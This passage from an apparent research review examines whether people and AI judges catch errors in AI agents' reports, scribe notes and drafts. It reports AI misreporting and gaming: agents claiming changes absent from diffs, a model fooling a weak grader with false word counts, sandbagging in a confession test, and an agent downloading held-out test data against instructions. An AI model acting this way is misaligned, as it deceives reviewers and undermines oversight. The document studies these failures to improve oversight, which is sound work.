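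By this standard, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were mismatched, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot. The overall rate is far below Yang and colleagues' 37%, mainly because this test is much cruder. It doesn't check individual claims, so it would probably pass the discount code description despite both bugs. On the hand-labeled examples, it found only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the examples it flagged were not mismatches.

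The researchers also sorted 432 partly or fully mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45%, the agent claimed changes that were not in the diff, in 22% it understated how much it had changed, and in 19% it left placeholder or generic text. Errors outside the report are most likely when the agent understates its changes, which leaves the reviewer with more code to check than the description suggests.

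Maintainers merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. But Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched ones, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Excluding Copilot, the rates calculated from the study's figures are 62% and 82%, a much smaller gap. The mismatched pull requests that maintainers did merge took 56 hours on average, compared with 16 for the rest. The breakdown by agent, which leaves out a few of these merges, implies averages of about 34 and 13 hours, so some very slow cases seem to account for much of the difference.

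An association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but this doesn't show that maintainers rejected pull requests because of their descriptions. The researchers advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and "work in progress" markers, which suggests that some of these agents hadn't finished the work, and a maintainer would reject an empty pull request even if its description were accurate.

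### Errors in notes by AI medical scribes

AI medical scribes turn a consultation into a clinical note, which the clinician then signs. The transcript provides an independent record to compare with the note, much as logs do for an agent's report, although the note describes other people's conversation rather than the scribe's own actions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes.

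AI models proposed thousands of possible errors. Two models tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important enough, a third settled disagreements, and 618 remained. These appeared in 177 notes (31%). A clinician with no other role in the study confirmed all 12 errors in a random sample. Some notes on telephone consultations described a physical examination that could not have happened. Another note used the name of a chemotherapy drug as the name of a patient whose real name was inaudible.

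Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues warn against concluding that these scribes leave little out. Their panel confirmed 25% of the suspected fabrications but only 6% of the suspected omissions. Reviewers can check a fabrication by looking for the fact in the transcript, but to confirm an omission they must also judge that the fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected about two-thirds because the fact seemed unimportant or outside the note's scope, and a quarter because it appeared elsewhere in the note.

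The number of errors confirmed depended heavily on how strict the reviewer was. On a fifth of the notes, one model confirmed 9% of suspected errors when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79% when told to judge like an informal reader about to sign. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. Counts of what agents leave out of their reports probably depend just as much on who decides what belonged there.

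### Reports designed to disclose failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report meant only to reveal what went wrong. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession" with three fields: the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed; whether it followed each one; and any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. In training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

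OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke violations. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke instructions, and OpenAI gives no overall figure for that. The model confessed to about 91% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and about 78% if it did so in a fifth of them.

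OpenAI describes the admission rate in one experiment, where the model had to write sentences of exact lengths and a weak AI judge graded the result. The model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty was the easier way to earn the reward, since a weak judge may struggle to count words but can easily confirm a specific admission.

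Barak and colleagues also checked where in the confession an admission appears, since the model may mention bad behavior under "uncertainties" without marking any instruction as broken. After training, the model was more likely to list the behavior as a failed instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

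When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its mistake. The expired-code bug is this kind of mistake. In a confession, the agent would probably list "refuse expired codes" as an instruction, but if it had counted the skipped test as a pass, it could honestly report that it had complied. It would consider refunds only if it thought of "refunds must still be correct" as an implied instruction. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might give honest answers to the questions it is asked "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

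## Experiments in which people check an agent's completed task

Omissions and false claims in an agent's report matter less if reviewers notice the errors anyway. A few experiments have tested whether they do by showing people an agent's work, some of it wrong, and recording what they catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three such studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web and runs code. As it works, it produces a text account of its plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots, which the researchers call a trace. The agent writes the text and software takes the screenshots, so a trace is partly a report and partly a log.

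### Small errors in web tasks

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Participants could watch the agent, correct it and ask it to try again, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together, rather than just how well people detected errors.

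Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

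Many participants focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. Nothing in the answer looked wrong, because a total based on an estimated ticket price is still plausible. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Another task, putting a pizza in an online cart, went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the agent reported three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Opening the cart would have exposed the error. In the remaining task, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers failed, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant recipes. Those omissions are closer to errors outside the report, because a list of recipes doesn't show which ones the agent left off.

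### Three ways to summarize a run

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The last display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct and could open the full trace at any time.

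| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did worst on wrong answers when they saw the display that most emphasized the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps looked reasonable. An agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution.

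However, each display came with its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly, so the errors shown with the requirements list may have been easier to find. The scoring differed too. Participants could answer "insufficient information", and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the cited format but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. The percentages come from small counts, which work out at 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23.

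If the requirements list did help, that may have been partly because people who used it went back to the original trace more often. They did so eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary, and they also took the longest. Some of them complained that the list was hard to connect to what the agent had done, which may be why they turned to the fuller trace, where they had a better chance of finding the error.

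### Green ticks that follow the agent's claims

The third study was a better-controlled comparison in which twelve new participants each judged eight completed tasks. Four tasks came with the ordinary trace and four with a version that added requirements, assumptions, highlights and links to the evidence. In each set of four, two of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers varied which tasks appeared with which display and asked for a verdict within about five minutes. Participants could use a web browser freely.

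| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all 48 | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

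The study doesn't give the counts in the first two rows, but its averages for accuracy and confidence imply them. The four-point gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms. The detection rate was 54% with either display.

The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could prompt them to check again. With the structured display, they were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the correct ones.

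The green ticks may be part of the reason. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted by the evidence. The researchers placed these marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace falsely claimed that the agent had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick. The display therefore resembled a pre-filled form, presenting the agent's claims as if someone had checked them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that false ticks raised confidence, but they changed the highlights and links at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of the ticks.

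An agent's own report might do worse than this display, because people compiled the list of assumptions and may have included some that an agent would have left out. Participants also had more freedom to check than many reviewers would use. Many participants repeated the task in the browser, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

The estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. For the detection rate, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points in either direction, based on a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, so the equal counts are only weak evidence that the display makes no difference to detection.

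The other results are uncertain too. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero, and that comparison is based on 11 missed errors per display. The study does show that people with experience of agents can accept wrong answers even when they can see the agent's assumptions and have several minutes to spare and a browser open. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, especially since it used only four different wrong answers.

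### Where people look when they check

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, also found that a new display made people faster and more confident without a clear gain in accuracy. The HANSEL tool picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and opens them live, with the agent's filters still applied and the relevant passages highlighted. It doesn't mark anything as correct. Fourteen people each checked eight completed tasks, half with HANSEL and half with a standard interface that listed the agent's sources. Both versions also showed the agent's steps. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer.

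When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer 68% of the time with HANSEL (19 of 28) and 61% of the time without it (17 of 28). These figures may understate detection, because a participant could notice an error but fail to correct it. Accuracy over all tasks was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average time on tasks that people got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds with HANSEL. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

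HANSEL changed where people checked the agent's work. With the standard interface, participants began about a quarter of their successful checks by redoing the task in their own browser. None did so with HANSEL. They completed half of their successful HANSEL checks without leaving the tool, compared with 5% for the standard interface.

The anchoring hypothesis predicts this shift in attention, but the shift did not measurably reduce accuracy. The kinds of error in the study may explain why. They included a wrongly sorted list and a search for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, both visible on the pages the agent used. If an agent had missed a cheaper apartment because it never opened a second website, its evidence pages might have looked fine. In a separate test, the tool also failed to select about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

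*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people's attention also narrowed when they supervised agents live. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants followed the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the rest of the page. Even so, in 14 of 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for a dark pattern when supervising the agent, mainly because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected. Someone reviewing finished work can be that strict only by rejecting more of it, including some sound work.

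Understanding what an agent did is also easier than finding what it did wrong. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a display of agents' runs on eight people. They answered 93% of questions about the runs correctly, taking 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds using an existing tool. But they knew from the questions what to look for. The hard part for a reviewer who misses the refund bug is thinking to ask when the shop saves the order's total. They could probably answer that question if someone asked it directly.

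### Code that passes its tests

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

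One silent defect resembled the refund bug in the discount code example. The agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. The researchers also traced where the other attempts failed.

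| What happened | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

"All checks pass" was true but gave no hint of the defect. Few people simply accepted the passing checks, and the most common failure was to run a check that could not expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. This supports one argument for fixed fields, that a specific claim can suggest a specific test. But a field would have helped here only if it had mentioned the requirement that the code failed to meet.

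In the five cases of unrecognized evidence, participants ran a test that exposed the defect and saw the result, but did not realize what it meant. A report that directed them to the right test would not have been enough unless it also stated the expected result.

Participants were again often confident when they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of that difference may be the time the repair took. Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which did not predict success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

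Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they learned that the agent could fool them, and 51% afterward. They learned this halfway through, when the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They were no more likely than before to check beyond the automatic tests, but more of their checks addressed the requirements. Practice may account for some of the gain. One participant also mentioned suspecting a trap, which few reviewers would do in ordinary work.

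This alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The detection rate might also be lower in practice because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, far more than a reviewer would normally expect. But the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

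The study doesn't show whether the passing checks made people less careful, because everyone had them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment that would help answer the same question about reports. Developers would review agents' changes with the diff alone, or with the diff plus the original prompt, a short summary of the reasons for the change, or the full record of the session. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false alarms, decisions to accept and review time. The design resembles Estes and colleagues' planned experiment.

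### Judging specific claims

A report's claims may be hard to judge even when they are precise. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that must be true when the program reaches it, such as a refund never exceeding the amount paid. Participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence. Adding plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

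These figures give a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. The programmers could partly tell good assertions from bad ones, but they missed about half of the bad ones even with the claim in front of them. This is a problem for the checking hypothesis, which assumes that people can usually spot a false claim once the agent makes it specific. However, an assertion is harder to check than "All 14 tests pass".

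Some reviewers may also ignore the report. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who worked with a coding agent preferred checking its code to reading its explanations. They ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important of the agent's features. But they were working alongside the agent, so they probably knew more about its changes than someone who first sees them in a pull request.

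### Checking an agent's paper with another agent

One of the smallest studies, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), found the largest difference between groups. It tested whether people find more errors in an agent's research if they can question a second agent about it. The DiscoveryAgent system carries out long scientific projects and saves a detailed log of every step. The researchers had AI write up one of its projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, as an academic paper. They then altered the paper so that it misrepresented the code or the logs in 36 places.

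Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed the paper. Each had an hour and kept their own time. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. They could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools. The other four also received the log and an "audit agent", an AI system that could search the paper, code and log and answer questions about them. It could not change anything or rerun the research.

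| Average per person | Paper and code | Paper, code, log and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different seeded errors found, of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one seeded error between them. Even with the agent, the average reviewer found only about 10% of the seeded errors in an hour. Some of the other errors reviewers reported may have been real, since the study counted only seeded errors and an AI-written paper could contain others.

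The choice of errors may have widened the gap. AI models proposed 75 alterations. The researchers removed the ones rated easy, which people would have spotted too quickly, along with duplicates and ones that would have been almost impossible to find in the time allowed. Some of the remaining errors may have contradicted only the log, which the group without the audit agent didn't have.

A more basic problem is that the comparison changed two things at once. One group had both the log and an AI audit agent that could search thousands of lines in the time a person takes to read a page. The agent might have found many of the errors from the code alone. People who had the log but no AI might have found hardly any, because they would have spent the hour searching it. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one with the log but no AI and one with an AI that could see only the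 paper and code.

An automated experiment in the same work helps answer part of this question. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. An AI auditor then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Its F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with the report alone.

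Since the auditor stayed the same, the difference in scores came from the record. Labeling every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so the low score means that the auditor identified few of the corrupted claims when it had only the report. An AI reviewer evidently finds few misrepresentations in a plausible report when it has nothing to compare the report with. But the control doesn't explain the human result, because the record included the code, which both groups of people had. It also provides little evidence about how well a person would use the log without AI help.

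In both experiments, the researchers planted errors by changing what a report said, so the studies didn't measure how well people or auditors find errors outside the report. The audit agent did help uncover one serious problem that nobody had planted. During an earlier run of the protein project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the data meant for its final test, despite instructions not to. The audit agent traced this to a particular round of the research, and the team restored an earlier version and continued from there with stricter controls.

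A second AI reviewer can also be wrong. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error in the paper and withdrew the claim only after the participant pointed to evidence in a figure. Someone who trusted the agent completely would have included the false error report in their review.

A log is also less useful if the evidence in it is hard to find. The researchers ran the same automated test on reports and records from two other AI systems, and the auditors did worse. One corruption removed from a coding agent's report the warning that it had used the same data both to choose and to evaluate its model. All three auditors that examined this case missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the record, scattered across separate experiments.

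## Experiments in which reviewers start from a machine's draft

An agent's report describes work that a reviewer still has to judge. In a related group of studies, a machine instead drafts the reviewer's own answer, such as a code review, a form entry or a reply to a patient, and the reviewer corrects it. Because the researchers know what each draft got right, what it got wrong and sometimes what it left out, they can test whether a draft helps reviewers with the points it covers and leads them to neglect the points it omits.

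### Code reviews that start from an AI's comments

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code. About three in ten made the program behave incorrectly, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

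The 29 developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. They completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In one, they worked without a draft. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, a model now well behind newer ones, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT reword it, but they told the developers that a machine had produced it.

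| | No draft | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues already in the draft | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the finished review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the finished review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the draft, average | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
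| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, but their finished reviews contained no more of the planted issues than reviews written from scratch. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted issues, and developers usually found half without help. If they had kept the issues GPT-4 found and then found half of the rest, their reviews would have contained 71% of the planted issues.

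The developers found only roughly 14% of the issues that GPT-4 had missed. The estimate rises to about 22% assuming they also threw out a tenth of the planted issues it had found. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's draft biased the developers, who barely looked beyond it.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 found the same easy issues that people find. In the extreme case, developers without a draft would find everything GPT-4 found and 14% of the rest, which also comes to 50%. The draft would then have had no effect on how well developers searched. A partial overlap seems more likely. If developers without a draft find 70% of the issues on GPT-4's list, they must also find about 36% of the others to reach 50% overall, and the draft would have cut that figure to 14%. A separate detection rate for the issues that GPT-4 missed would settle the question.

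Developers commented on about as many lines in a typical review with a draft as without one, but those who started from the same draft tended to comment on the same places, so their reviews covered fewer different lines in total. Some of this overlap is automatic, because they had all kept the same comments from the draft. Comments also don't always show where people looked.

Subtracting the points the developers kept from the draft leaves about 4.7 issues that they added themselves per review, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Few of those additions can have been planted issues, which were more severe on average. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other issues that people found without a draft and 1.6 for other issues that GPT-4 found. One of GPT-4's comments was that a function's logic was sound and that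 it might benefit from more explanation.

In the complete-review condition, developers ended up with nearly every planted issue, so a draft that misses nothing is clearly valuable. But this condition can't show whether a draft makes developers overlook issues outside it, because the review contained every planted issue. A developer who accepted every comment without reading the code would have scored 100%. The developers do seem to have read the code, since on average they took almost an hour and added 5.6 issues of their own.

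Current models would probably produce drafts closer to the complete review than GPT-4 did. Fewer issues would then fall outside the draft, so neglecting them would do less harm. The remaining issues could still be hard to find, partly because people who rarely find anything beyond the draft may stop looking.

Neither kind of draft saved time. Reviews with drafts took longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the complete-review condition, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those writing from scratch. Confidence did not differ significantly either.

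The study was small, and the two equal medians make its main result look more certain than it is. In the statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost the same with and without GPT-4's draft, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. For a developer who finds 50% of issues alone, that interval corresponds to finding between 33% and 67% with the draft. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to review the code themselves before opening the AI's comments, but they did not test that order.

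### Forms that arrive with the answers filled in

A filled-in form gives the reviewer less freedom than a draft review, because each entry is either right or wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues studied 2,784 crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A value above each table gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year "according to the AI", and the person had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and deliberately included errors.

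The researchers varied three things at random. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Half had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. Half could win a 75 pence bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

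Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer values. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared in a model that accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra step seems to have shifted the criterion toward acceptance without making people much better at telling correct values from wrong ones. A review tool could easily have the same effect if it let people approve an agent's work with one click but asked them to explain every rejection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the entries and another correct them.

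Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. These null results are stronger evidence than most because the study was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or the task too hard for extra effort to help.

The result for early errors is more surprising, because a reviewer who has just seen three wrong values in a row has good reason to check the next one carefully. But people learn from an error only if they notice it, and participants apparently did not find out whether their answers were right. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, people fixed more silent defects after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed.

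The researchers surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week before the experiment and found that attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Skeptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct values, but that advantage depends on how common errors are. Four in seven values were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%, only about ten points below the average participant. If one value in twenty were wrong, unnecessary rejections would lower the skeptics' scores much more. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between skeptics and enthusiasts may explain part of the result.

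How often people caught an error depended heavily on what they needed to know. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or type of emission, which they could find by comparing the value with the table. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the task's rules about which figures count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In another table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct AI value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The refund bug in the discount code example is closer to the rule-based errors than to those a simple comparison exposes.

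The study had no group that filled in the form from scratch, so it can't show whether the AI's values made people less accurate. Participants also answered questions about one value at a time, so there was nothing outside the form for them to miss.

### Doctors who check AI-drafted replies

Omissions are easier to study in free text. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four.

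The reviewers' opinions of the drafts poorly reflected how well they had checked them. Afterward, 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which collects published figures on how often people notice omissions. If drafts mainly direct attention to what they contain, physicians should have missed more omissions than false statements. But only four drafts contained errors, so the comparison rests on between one and three examples of each type, and a different choice of errors could have changed the result.

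Medical training may also have helped the doctors notice omissions. A doctor who reads a patient's description of chest pain expects the reply to mention emergency care, and may notice if it doesn't. A code reviewer would need experience with that particular shop's software to have a similar expectation about refunds.

The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote replies without a draft, so it does not show how many of these errors physicians would have made on their own. A physician might also forget the warning that the AI left out. The detection rate of about one in three measures how well people correct a draft, but it does not show whether patients would be better off if physicians wrote without drafts.

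In real clinics, staff may not start from the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a health system in New York used 19% of drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including many that needed no answer, so the professionals did not necessarily read and reject the other 81%.

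The drafts also don't reliably save time, which matches the result for code review. The scoping review reports inconsistent savings, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which suggests that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. If so, a busy doctor can either write the reply from scratch or check the draft less carefully than it needs.

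### AI reviewers and missing information

AI reviewers seem to have much more trouble detecting omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues tested models that judge whether a clinical note is sound by reading the transcript of the consultation. The researchers work for a company that uses such models in its own evaluations. They checked notes against the transcripts, then made a faulty copy of each, either by removing one fact or by adding or changing one.

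Across eight versions, the AI judge scored the faulty copy of a note lower than the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or changed a fact, but in only 50% to 63% when they had removed one. Ties count as half, so random guessing would score 50%. When the judge saw one note at a time, as it would in practice, no version flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

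Changing the question helped little. Two versions that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Asking the same judge eight times and combining its answers made little difference. A model from another company showed the same pattern, though it found more of the omissions.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves it no text to check. This fits Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which the weakest AI reviewer became far better at rejecting incomplete patches once it was given a note describing what was missing.

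The most effective remedy was to list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then search the note for each one. A system that worked this way flagged 25% of notes with an omission and 3% of complete notes. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, and gave it room to reason, flagged 37% and 6%. Both methods usually missed the omission when the missing fact also appeared in passing elsewhere in the note.

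A code reviewer could similarly list what a change must preserve before reading the agent's description. But while a transcript contains every fact that a note could have left out, no source lists everything that a code change might break, so someone would still have to think of refunds.

The contrast between physicians and AI judges is suggestive at best, because they did different tasks and Fox and colleagues did not ask people to check their notes. The other human figures they collect are higher than the physicians' but also come from different tasks. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found about 50% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to spot than missing facts because they often leave a sentence that reads strangely.

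### Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms

Radiology has a much longer record of people working with a machine's suggestions. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides which of them need follow-up. Cancers that the software marks correspond to errors inside an agent's report, and unmarked cancers to errors outside it.

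*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* divides missed cancers into those that radiologists never notice on the image and those that they see but dismiss as harmless. The software's marks mainly address the first kind. But they may also draw attention away from the rest of the image, which would make radiologists miss more of the unmarked cancers than they would without the software.

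Early estimates of the benefit barely accounted for this risk. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and CAD could have reduced that share by 77%. This estimate holds only if radiologists recognize the marked cancers as cancers and still find as many of the unmarked ones as they did without CAD.

A study by Freer and Ulissey, which the same review describes, gives a more realistic picture. Introducing CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%. Of 49 cancers, the radiologists detected 41 and the software 40. These figures imply that the software marked eight cancers the radiologists had missed and failed to mark nine they had found. A radiologist who looked only at the marked areas would therefore have done slightly worse than one who ignored the software. The share of women called back for more tests rose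 from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

That last figure suggests one way CAD differs from agents' reports. A radiologist who dismisses almost every mark soon learns that a mark means little. Most claims in a typical agent report are probably true, so a reviewer has more reason to rely on them. Results from CAD may therefore understate how strongly a report guides attention.

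US rules also limit the harm that CAD can do. According to the review, the Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the software's marks, and forbids them to drop a finding because the software left it unmarked. If they follow these rules, the software can only add to what they have already found. It could still do harm if they looked less carefully the first time because they expected help later.

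Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) tested computer-aided detection software on especially difficult cases in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. They mixed 89 mammograms from women without cancer with 31 from women who had screened negative but developed cancer within two years. Nineteen radiologists read all of them without the software and then with it. They identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the software and in 42% with it.

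Part of the ten-point gain may come from a second look, because the radiologists always read the mammograms without CAD first and then with it. About a quarter of the mammograms in the set showed a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, so the radiologists had good reason to search the unmarked areas carefully. They might not do so in ordinary practice.

Results from ordinary practice are less encouraging. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from CAD and a significantly lower detection rate with it. Radiologists may have relied on the software and overlooked cancers it had not marked, but the overall detection rate does not show whether the missed cancers were the unmarked ones. CAD use was also not randomized, so other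 differences between the readings with and without it could have contributed.

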